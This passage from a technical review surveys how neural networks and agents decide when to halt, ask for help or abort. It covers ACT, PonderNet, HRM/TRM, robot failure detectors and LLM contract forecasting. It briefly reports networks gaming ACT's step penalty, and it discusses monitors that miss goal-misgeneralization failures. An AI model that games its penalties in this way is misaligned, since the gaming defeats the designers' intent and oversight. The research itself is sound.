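Most later methods build on one that Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced under the abbreviation ACT. After each step $n$, a halting unit outputs a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network adds these numbers up and stops at step $N$, when the total reaches a limit just below 1. Its answer is a weighted average of the answers at every step. Each step before the last has weight $h_n$, and the last step gets the remainder $R$:

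$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{k=1}^{n} h_k \ge 0.99\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} h_k$$

Suppose the halting outputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, so the network stops at step 3, and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the network put the probability that a statement is true at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at the three steps, its final answer would be the weighted average, 0.67.

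If time were free, the network would tend to continue for as long as possible. Training therefore adds a charge to the ordinary loss, with a time penalty $\tau$ that the designer chooses:

$$\hat L = L + \tau\,(N + R)$$

In the example, $N + R$ is 3.3. Raising the second halting output from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers $N + R$ to 3.2. If that output is 0.79, the first two outputs together reach the limit, so the network stops one step earlier and $N + R$ drops to 2.8.

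In one of Graves's tests, a network had to work out whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. A small network that answered in one step was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a low time penalty $\tau$, the average error was below 5%, but the results depended heavily on $\tau$.

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, treating each halting output as a probability of stopping. The networks learned to evade this penalty by outputting a value just below the limit at step 1, then zeros, and finally a value high enough to stop. The expected number of steps was low because nearly all the probability fell on step 1. But the answer still came mostly from the last step, where the networks made their outputs large enough to make up for that step's small weight. A high halting output at step 1 therefore didn't mean that an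 answer was ready.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, made halting random. Their halting output $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping there is

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1-\lambda_j)$$

With outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the probabilities of stopping at the first three steps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.16, which leaves 0.24 for later steps. After training, the network makes a random draw at each step to decide whether to stop, and it gives the answer from the step where it stops instead of an average.

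The training loss weights the error at each step, $L_n$, by the probability of stopping there. A second term pulls the halting probabilities towards a reference distribution $p_G$, whose average number of steps the designer sets:

$$L = \sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_G)$$

This setting was easier to choose than ACT's time penalty. On Graves's task, networks with a reference average of 10 steps ended up using about 3. Banino and colleagues also trained networks on lists containing up to 48 ones and minus ones, then tested them on lists containing 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and increased its computation to about 5 steps, while ACT did no better than guessing.

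### Worth another step, or already right?

Both methods train the halting output to stop when further steps would not reduce the error enough to be worthwhile, rather than training it on whether the answer is correct. The invented numbers below illustrate how this differs from estimating success.

| Puzzle | Chance the answer is right now | Chance after more steps | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
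| Already solved | 0.95 | 0.95 | Stop |
| Unfinished | 0.20 | 0.80 | Continue |
| Hopeless | 0.02 | 0.02 | Stop |

A well-trained ACT or PonderNet halting head should stop both when the model has solved a puzzle and when further computation won't help it solve one, so the head's output doesn't distinguish success from failure.

The behaviour can still resemble hesitation. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained image classifiers that were penalised for relying on later steps. The networks relied on later steps more when part of an image was covered, although they had never trained on such images. The time they spent on each image also partly matched human reaction times, even after the researchers controlled for the image's difficulty. But the networks had no output trained to predict whether they would be right. They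 only learned where more time would reduce error enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Halt and continue values

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained a halting head on correctness. Their model, HRM, is a network with 27 million weights that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and a set of visual pattern puzzles called ARC-AGI. It works in segments, each of which updates its internal state and produces a complete answer. After segment $m$, the head outputs one value for halting and another for continuing. Their training targets are

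$$G^m_{\text{halt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad G^m_{\text{continue}} = \max\big(Q^{m+1}_{\text{halt}},\, Q^{m+1}_{\text{continue}}\big)$$

The halt value estimates the chance that the current answer is right, and the continue value estimates the chance of ending with a right answer if the network keeps computing. The network stops when the halt value is higher than the continue value or when it has run a maximum number of segments. If the halt value is 0.20 and the continue value is 0.80, the network continues. If they are 0.03 and 0.02, it stops, although its answer is almost certainly wrong.

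These values can distinguish all three puzzles in the table, and both concern this particular network's success. But HRM has no penalty for extra segments, so both values should be close to 1 once its answer is right and stable. Small errors in the estimates may then determine when it stops.

Accounts differ on whether HRM's published results depend on this choice. Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles and compared a version that halts adaptively with versions that use a fixed number of segments. The adaptive version was about as accurate and used far fewer segments on average. But Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) writes in *Less is More* that HRM halts early only during training and runs all 16 segments when tested.

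Both accounts could be right if they concern different experiments. HRM's main results come from models trained on about 1,000 examples per task, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether the model stopped early in those tests. If the model ran all 16 segments, the halt and continue values had no effect on its answers, so the head fails the use condition in those results, though it meets the condition in a version that stops early on new puzzles.

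### A simpler classifier

Training the continue value requires an extra pass through HRM for every update. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the continue value in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million weights. TRM's head has a single output $q$, trained to predict whether the current answer is entirely correct. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM solved 87.4% with this head and 86.1% with HRM's pair of values, which was not a significant difference. HRM solved 55%.

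Because the classifier evaluates only the current answer, it can't distinguish an unfinished puzzle from a hopeless one. During training, TRM moves on to a new puzzle when the estimated probability that the answer is correct exceeds 50%. HRM's version of early stopping reduced training from 16 segments per Sudoku puzzle to fewer than two on average. After training, TRM doesn't use the classifier and always runs 16 steps.

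Jolicoeur-Martineau also removed the halting mechanism from training, and TRM became much worse at solving new puzzles, probably because it spent too long on the same examples. As in the worked ablation, the head mattered only for training.

### Choosing among 100 attempts

In May 2026, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) presented a use for the neglected output. The paper first examined what happened inside TRM as it worked on puzzles. When TRM failed, its internal state usually kept moving around one small region and the head's estimate stayed low. By the end, the head's output was typically about +6 for right answers and −6 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of 99.8% and 0.2%.

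TRM always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so the head's output could not be used to choose between answers. Sghaier and colleagues produced different answers, without any retraining, by adding random noise to the internal state at every step. They ran TRM 100 times on each puzzle and kept the answer from the run with the highest head output. On one puzzle that TRM normally fails, 8 of the 100 noisy runs found the solution.

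The table shows the results on a validation set of five kinds of logic puzzle.

| Method of choosing among 100 runs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 80.0% |
| Most common answer | 86.2% |
| Highest head output | 94.6% |
| Perfect chooser | 96.0% |

A single noisy run also solved 80.0%, so using the head added 14.6 percentage points, about nine-tenths of what a perfect chooser would have added. The random choice serves as the shuffled control here, as it did in Xu and colleagues' test. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because TRM run without noise for the same total of 1,600 steps solved only 83.4%.

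The head has the same weights in both systems, but in ordinary TRM it is a by-product of training, while the new system uses it to determine the answer. Whether the estimate meets the use condition therefore depends only on the surrounding program, as with the PPO critics reused in a tree search.

Sghaier and colleagues also used the head to stop early. They ran one noisy attempt after another and accepted the first answer with an estimated probability above 90%. This solved 94.9% of the puzzles with an average of 76 steps each. When they ran 50 attempts at once, accuracy fell to 92.3%, because a wrong answer was more likely to cross the threshold first.

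### What the classifier detects

All 100 runs concern the same puzzle, so the head can't choose well among them by estimating the puzzle's difficulty. This sets it apart from the language-model critic whose early estimates mostly separated easy problems from hard ones. The head might still work by checking whether the answer obeys the rules of Sudoku. That would be a judgement about the grid, because an answer that obeys the rules is right no matter what produced it.

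One experiment shows that the head's estimate is at least tied to TRM's internal state. Sghaier and colleagues randomly varied the symbols in TRM's written answer to produce alternatives. The head gave every alternative the same score, because its input is the internal state, not the written answer. The head can therefore evaluate TRM's own attempt but can't check an answer from another source.

The head was less reliable on some tasks:

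- *Mazes.* With 100 runs per maze, the head's choices matched the recorded solution in 84.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the most common answer and 95.7% for a perfect chooser. Many mazes have several shortest paths, but the most common answer still did better when the researchers accepted any of them.
- *Queens puzzles.* TRM had to place queens on a 16 by 16 board so that none attacked another. With 20 runs, the head's choices were right 75.5% of the time and the most common answer 43.1%. The most common wrong output was the original, unfinished board, which the head almost always rejected.
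- *Sudoku with heavy noise.* When the researchers increased the noise from 0.3 to 1.0, the accuracy of the head's choices on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 98.5% to 80.0%. Nearly every puzzle still had a correct answer among its 25 runs, and taking the most common answer cost at most 4 points.

The Sudoku result resembles the case of the robot with noisy leg motors. Noise disrupted the network's computation and made its estimates less accurate. Unlike the robot's frozen critic, the head receives a state that the noise has changed, but its estimates still became unreliable.

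Sghaier and colleagues also tried to use the estimate to guide the computation. At each step, they pushed the internal state in the direction that would raise the head's estimate, and also added noise. Noise alone worked equally well, so the head gave no measurable help in finding a solution, although it could help choose between finished attempts.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found a similar gap in HRM between detecting errors and using that information. Probes trained on HRM's internal states predicted whether a cell in a Sudoku grid broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether its digit was right with about 83% accuracy. But erasing the directions that the probes read changed HRM's performance no more than erasing random directions did. By comparison, setting one of HRM's two internal states entirely to zero at every step reduced the share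 of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points.

HRM may therefore carry information about its mistakes without using it to correct them. The evidence is incomplete, because the same information could lie along directions that Rodrigues and Kang did not erase. They also ran all 16 segments in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the interventions would change when HRM stops.

### A halting head fitted after training

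Researchers can also add a halting head to a finished network. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, modified open language models from the Qwen3 family so that three of their middle layers could run several times before the model produced an answer. They added a memory of earlier loops and trained these additions while keeping the original weights fixed. They then froze the additions too and trained only a halting head. Its target is whether any later loop would reduce the error on the answer by more than a small margin $\delta$:

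$$y_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \min_{t'>t} L_{t'} < L_t - \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The head therefore predicts whether more computation will help. The model decides whether to halt based on its internal state, after processing the question and before writing any of the answer. Hampton's monkeys similarly had to accept or decline a test before seeing the choices.

The main experiment tested a model with 1.7 billion weights on 2,400 mathematics questions. The model answered 50.0% correctly with one loop, 54.7% with two, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. With the halting head and a minimum of two loops, it reached 56.9% at an average of 2.04 loops. The head stopped at the minimum on 97.3% of questions and continued on the other 65 or so. The extra loops corrected 56 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong.

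All the other weights were the same with and without the head, so the gain over two loops came from the head's decisions. Giving extra loops to 65 questions chosen at random would probably have achieved little, since giving every question eight loops lowered accuracy. The head still fell well short of the 61.0% that choosing the best number of loops for every question would have given.

Wang, Feng and colleagues compared this head with others on the same model. One was trained on whether the model's current prediction was wrong, and it reached 55.7% with 2.1 loops. They suggest that it did worse because it couldn't distinguish questions that more computation would help from those that were too hard. A method that stops when the model is confident enough reached 54.1% with 5.6 loops.

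Heads trained with the ACT and PonderNet objectives always stopped after one loop, at every penalty strength tested. With a two-loop minimum, they always stopped after two. Wang, Feng and colleagues caution that this result applies to adding the methods to a frozen model, whereas ACT and PonderNet originally trained the whole network together.

The successful head meets the use condition, and its target depends on what this model can do with extra loops. But it estimates how much the model can still improve, not how likely it is to succeed, so its output should be low both when the answer is already right and when no number of loops would make it right. This is enough to decide when to stop, but deciding whether to trust the answer requires an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed.

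### A Sokoban agent that walks in circles

An agent may also learn to take more time without any halting head. For example, the Sokoban network that stores its plans in path channels does the same amount of computation before every move. But its memory carries over between moves, so a move that doesn't change the puzzle gives it more time to plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network of this design often walks in circles at the start of a level before pushing a box. Two results suggest that the circling has a purpose. The network's plans, as read by a probe, changed 60% faster during circles than at other times. A version trained with the option to stand still, at a smaller penalty than moving, replaced some of the walking with standing still, but the total number of steps it spent in circles stayed the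 same.

When the network processed the opening position six more times before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels. The benefit was larger on levels with longer solutions. On some levels where placing the first box carelessly can make the puzzle unsolvable, the network normally placed that box about four moves too early. The extra processing prevented this.

The rewards explain why training could produce such behaviour. A circle of four moves brings a total penalty of 0.4, while finishing a level gives a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, a circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by four percentage points, or somewhat less because finishing also ends the penalty for each move.

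It is less clear what triggers the network's pacing. The value head can't, because the policy doesn't receive its output. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for an internal estimate of how good each plan was and found none, though they have low confidence in this negative result. The network could have learned to pace on certain kinds of board, just as the dolphin could have learned to skip certain tones.

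The network might also pace because its plan is incomplete, with a weak or unfinished path in its memory making it less likely to push a box. This would come closer to the own-prospects condition than a learned response to the board would, because a slower planner would have a less complete plan in the same position and should wait longer. But this signal would measure how far planning had progressed, and a complete plan can still be wrong.

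An experimenter could test this by weakening or strengthening the path channels while leaving the board unchanged. If weakening them made the network pace for longer and strengthening them made it push a box sooner, the state of its plan would be controlling the delay. If neither change affected the pacing, the cue would more likely come from the board.

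## Choosing goals, asking for help and aborting a task

The Sokoban network can delay its first push, but it still has to play the level it receives. Other agents can pick a different task, hand control to a person or give up partway through, much as Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test. A forecast of success would help with all of these choices, but agents can also make them without one.

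### Practising what is improving

A robot that learns many skills has to decide which one to practise next. It wastes time if it practises a skill it has mastered or one that is impossible. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) studied this choice with a simulated robot arm that could reach for a point, push a cube, pick up and place a cube, or stack one cube on another.

In one episode out of ten, the arm tests itself on a random task, without the random movements it otherwise makes to explore. Its competence $C_i$ at task $i$ is the share of successes in its last $l$ tests of that task. Its *learning progress* $LP_i$ is the change in competence since $l$ tests earlier. If there are $N$ kinds of task, the arm picks task $i$ with probability

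$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$, the share of random choices, is 0.2. Competence has stayed at 0.98 for reaching and 0 for stacking, but has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 for pushing and from 0.2 to 0.3 for picking up. The arm then chooses pushing 65% of the time, picking up 25%, and reaching and stacking 5% each. Because the formula uses the absolute value, the arm also returns to skills that are getting worse.

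Partway through training, Colas and colleagues shifted the perceived position of one cube, which made the arm suddenly worse at pushing it. Arms that chose tasks by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for arms that chose tasks at random. Learning progress also determined which stored experience the arms trained on, so the choice of task may account for only part of the faster recovery.

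Keeping a separate test record for each task becomes impractical when there are thousands of tasks. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language-model agent in a text game with 25,000 goals. Each goal combined an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a set of available objects. About 80% of the goals were impossible, for example because there was no water for the plants, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

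MAGELLAN learns an estimate $C_\theta(g)$ of the probability that the agent will achieve goal $g$. A separately trained version of the agent's language model processes the goal, and a small network turns the result into a probability. Training compares this probability with the outcomes of recent episodes. The program also keeps older copies of the estimator's weights, and calculates learning progress from the difference:

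$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \big|\,C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\,\big|$$

Here $N$ is the age of the older copy, measured in updates. Success at growing one plant also raises the estimates for other plants, because the language model learns similar representations for similar goals.

After 500,000 episodes, agents trained with MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goal. No other method did this without expert help. A method that received expert-made groups of goals, including one group with all the impossible goals, learned faster. On goals kept out of training, MAGELLAN's average error was 0.01 for grasping objects, 0.05 for growing plants, 0.08 for herbivores and 0.30 for carnivores. A method that kept a separate record for each goal had to assume zero competence at every new goal. Its error averaged 0.53, and was zero for carnivores only because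 its agents never learned to grow them.

A fixed estimate of difficulty would be the same in the old and new copies, so learning progress would be zero for every goal. The method therefore needs an estimate that changes with the agent's ability, as the own-prospects condition requires. (Progress will also appear if only the estimator's accuracy improves.) The estimate directly determines what the agent attempts next, but only during training. The experimenters assign the goals during testing, so the experiments don't show an agent with fixed weights choosing tasks by its competence.

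A planning agent could use a similar estimate after training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planners with an estimator that can reject a proposed target, and notes that evaluating a target depends partly on whether the agent can reach it.

### Handing control to a person

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, trained robots to imitate a person and to ask that person to take over when necessary. The robot asks for either of two reasons. One is novelty, which it measures by how much an ensemble of policies disagrees about the next action. The other is risk:

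$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot's present policy will complete the task. The robot hands over control if

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a) > \beta$$

The supervisor sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at a level that only that share of past states exceeded. The thresholds therefore don't correspond to any fixed chance of failure. Once they had adjusted, a robot that nearly always failed would ask for help about as often as one that nearly always succeeded, so the risk estimate mainly affects when a robot asks.

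In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with help. A version that used only the risk estimate succeeded in 49 of 100 alone and 12 of 20 with help, and a version that used only novelty succeeded in 49 of 100 alone and 18 of 20 with help. Help made little measurable difference when only predicted failure prompted it, although 20 attempts is a small sample and the risk-only robot asked less often. Success with help also depends on the helper's skill, so it is only indirect evidence that the robot asked at the right moments.

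### Detecting failure during an attempt

Newer robots often use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models can attempt tasks they were never trained on, but they fail at many of them. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses such a model's internal features to compute a failure score $s_t$ at each moment. The detector learns from recorded successes and failures.

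The alarm threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method for setting limits from past data. The researchers collect successful attempts and calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment, plus a margin $h_t$. The alarm goes off when

$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t$$

The detector's margin is set wide enough that no more than a chosen share of successful attempts, say 15%, should ever trigger a false alarm. This limit holds only if new attempts resemble the ones used to set the margin, and it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. On tasks the detector had not been trained on, false alarms exceeded the limit in three of the five test settings.

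In simulation, SAFE's better version had an average AUC of 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, its AUC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on but only 0.64 on unseen ones. If a robot stopped at every alarm, detection this weak would interrupt many good attempts or miss many bad ones.

Elapsed time could have made the detector look better than it was. In one simulator, successful attempts ended as soon as the robot finished, while failed ones continued until time ran out, so a detector that only counted seconds would have separated them perfectly. The researchers therefore compared scores at the same moment in every attempt at a task.

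In one setting, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these warnings were probably based on the task or the starting layout, not on mistakes in the attempt. They could be useful forecasts, but they may reflect the task's difficulty more than the robot's competence.

Failures vary so much that it is hard to collect examples of them all, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a detector called FAIL-Detect on successful attempts alone. The most reliable score they tested measures how unusual the robot's observations are, which makes it closer to a novelty signal than to a success estimate. They report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score in each test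 averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was picked after each test.

Unfamiliar conditions caused many false alarms. When a real robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a spatula next to it, or clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful attempt. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those successes first.

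The SAFE researchers let the robot's attempts continue after an alarm, much as AlphaGo Zero plays some games to the end even when it seems to be losing. The alarms therefore didn't affect the robot's behaviour, and the detector would meet the use condition only if an alarm stopped the robot or called for help.

### Asking too late

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level was skilful but pursued the wrong goal, which makes it a useful test case for requests for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent the same way and paired it with a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

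Five of the methods for deciding when to ask used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, the agent might ask for help when the probability of its most likely action was lower than in 80% of training steps. With each of the five methods, the agent collected more coins than it did alone. But it made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely asked when it was near the coin.

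Uncertainty about an action is different from doubt about success. An agent can assign 99% probability to running right even as this takes it past the coin. Its action probabilities were therefore poor warnings of this failure, though they probably reflected how certain its next move was.

Asking for help at random worked significantly better than all five methods at the same request rate, probably because the mentor's help was then spread throughout the level. Two anomaly detectors, one applied to the screen image and one to the agent's internal features, did better than the action-based methods, but the better detector only matched random requests. Without the comparison to random requests, any of these methods could have seemed successful.

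To find out what a better method could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, using the test levels themselves. The controller given the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both did far better than the earlier methods, but only the first responded to the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no monitor that reads only those features could detect that the agent was about to miss the coin. A detector like SAFE, which also relies on the policy's features, could have the same limitation.

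### Stopping while recovery is possible

Some mistakes only end an attempt, while others leave a robot stuck until a person rescues it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots with two policies, one for the task and one for returning to the start. Before the robot carries out an action $a$ proposed by the task policy, the program checks the return policy's action value. If

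$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

the robot doesn't take the action, and the return policy takes control. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is roughly the probability of getting back. It estimates whether the robot can recover, not whether it will complete the task, so a robot that is failing harmlessly will carry on.

In a small grid world, raising the abort threshold $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the time to learn the task. Raising the threshold by 0.4 has the same effect on the decision to abort as lowering every estimate by 0.4, so the experiment shows that the estimate affects behaviour in the right direction. In a task where the robot could knock a puck out of reach, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward.

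The estimates came from an ensemble of networks. With a single network, the puck robot failed to learn the task and still needed many resets. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

In another of their experiments, the task policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the return policy had to put it back. As the return policy improved, aborts happened further from the hole. The hole and peg stayed the same, so the robot was going further because it had become better at putting the peg back, or at least because its estimates of that ability had improved.

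### Language models that accept or decline work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for a faulty one. The model stated its probability of success $p$ and then accepted or declined. Accepting earns $2p - 1$ dollars on average, so a model maximising its average profit would accept whenever $p$ was above 0.5. The models could solve about half of the tasks, but all of them were overconfident, even after several failures. Their decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the decisions, since the same internal computation could have produced both. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted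 fewer contracts and only slightly because they got better at picking the right ones. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may forecast better.

### Separating competence from difficulty

An agent that declines hard tasks could be using an estimate of its own ability or only an estimate of the task's difficulty. To separate them, an experimenter needs to vary both skill and difficulty:

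- *Change the skill and keep the task fixed,* for example by adding motor noise. After a few attempts, the agent's estimate should fall and it should decline more often. An estimate of difficulty would stay the same.
- *Change the task and keep the skill fixed.* The estimate should fall for harder tasks. Both kinds of estimate pass this test, which is why it isn't enough.
- *Swap the estimates of two agents with different skills* while they face the same task. If the estimates contain information about each agent's competence, both should make worse choices.

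Suppose a strong robot lands 95% of its jumps over narrow gaps and 80% over wide ones, while a weak robot lands 75% and 30%. Both kinds of gap are equally common. Landing a jump earns 1, falling earns 0 and taking the bridge instead always earns 0.7. Each robot jumps if the estimate it receives is above 0.7.

| Estimates that the robot receives | Strong robot's average reward | Weak robot's average reward |
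|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.875 | 0.725 |
| The other robot's, for the same gap | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| The average of both robots' | 0.825 | 0.725 |

The weak robot tries to jump wide gaps and usually falls when it uses the strong robot's estimates, while the strong robot avoids wide gaps it could usually clear when it uses the weak robot's. The swapped estimates are still higher for narrow gaps than for wide ones, so the swap preserves information about difficulty and removes only information about which robot is jumping. Shuffling estimates between episodes would remove both.

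The average of the two estimates depends only on the gap, so it measures difficulty. Using the average doesn't make the weak robot's choices worse, because it happens to lead to the same choices as the robot's own estimates. The experimenter should therefore test several levels of skill. Swapping estimates between equally skilled robots is another control. If that also makes their choices worse, the swap is probably disrupting something other than information about competence.

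The sensor experiment by Colas and colleagues comes close to the skill part of this test. They made the arm worse at one task without changing the task, and the arm then practised that task more. But their comparison arm chose at random, so it lacked information about difficulty as well as skill. With MAGELLAN, skill changes during training and the goals vary widely, but the estimator learns at the same time as the agent. The same is true of the peg experiment. The $V_0$ value model's comparison of two versions of a language model held the task fixed, but it measured predictions rather than choices. None of these experiments swapped estimates between agents of different skill.

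Existing data may be enough for part of the test. SAFE recorded three robot models on the same ten simulated tasks, with the same set of starting layouts and success rates from 54% to 85%. One could check whether the failure scores from one model's attempts predict another model's failures from the same layouts. If they predicted those failures as well as the other model's own scores did, the detectors would mostly be measuring difficulty. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts from many language models on the same 1,140 programming tasks, which would allow a similar comparison. Neither comparison would show whether an agent uses its estimate, so the swap would still need agents that act on the estimates they receive.
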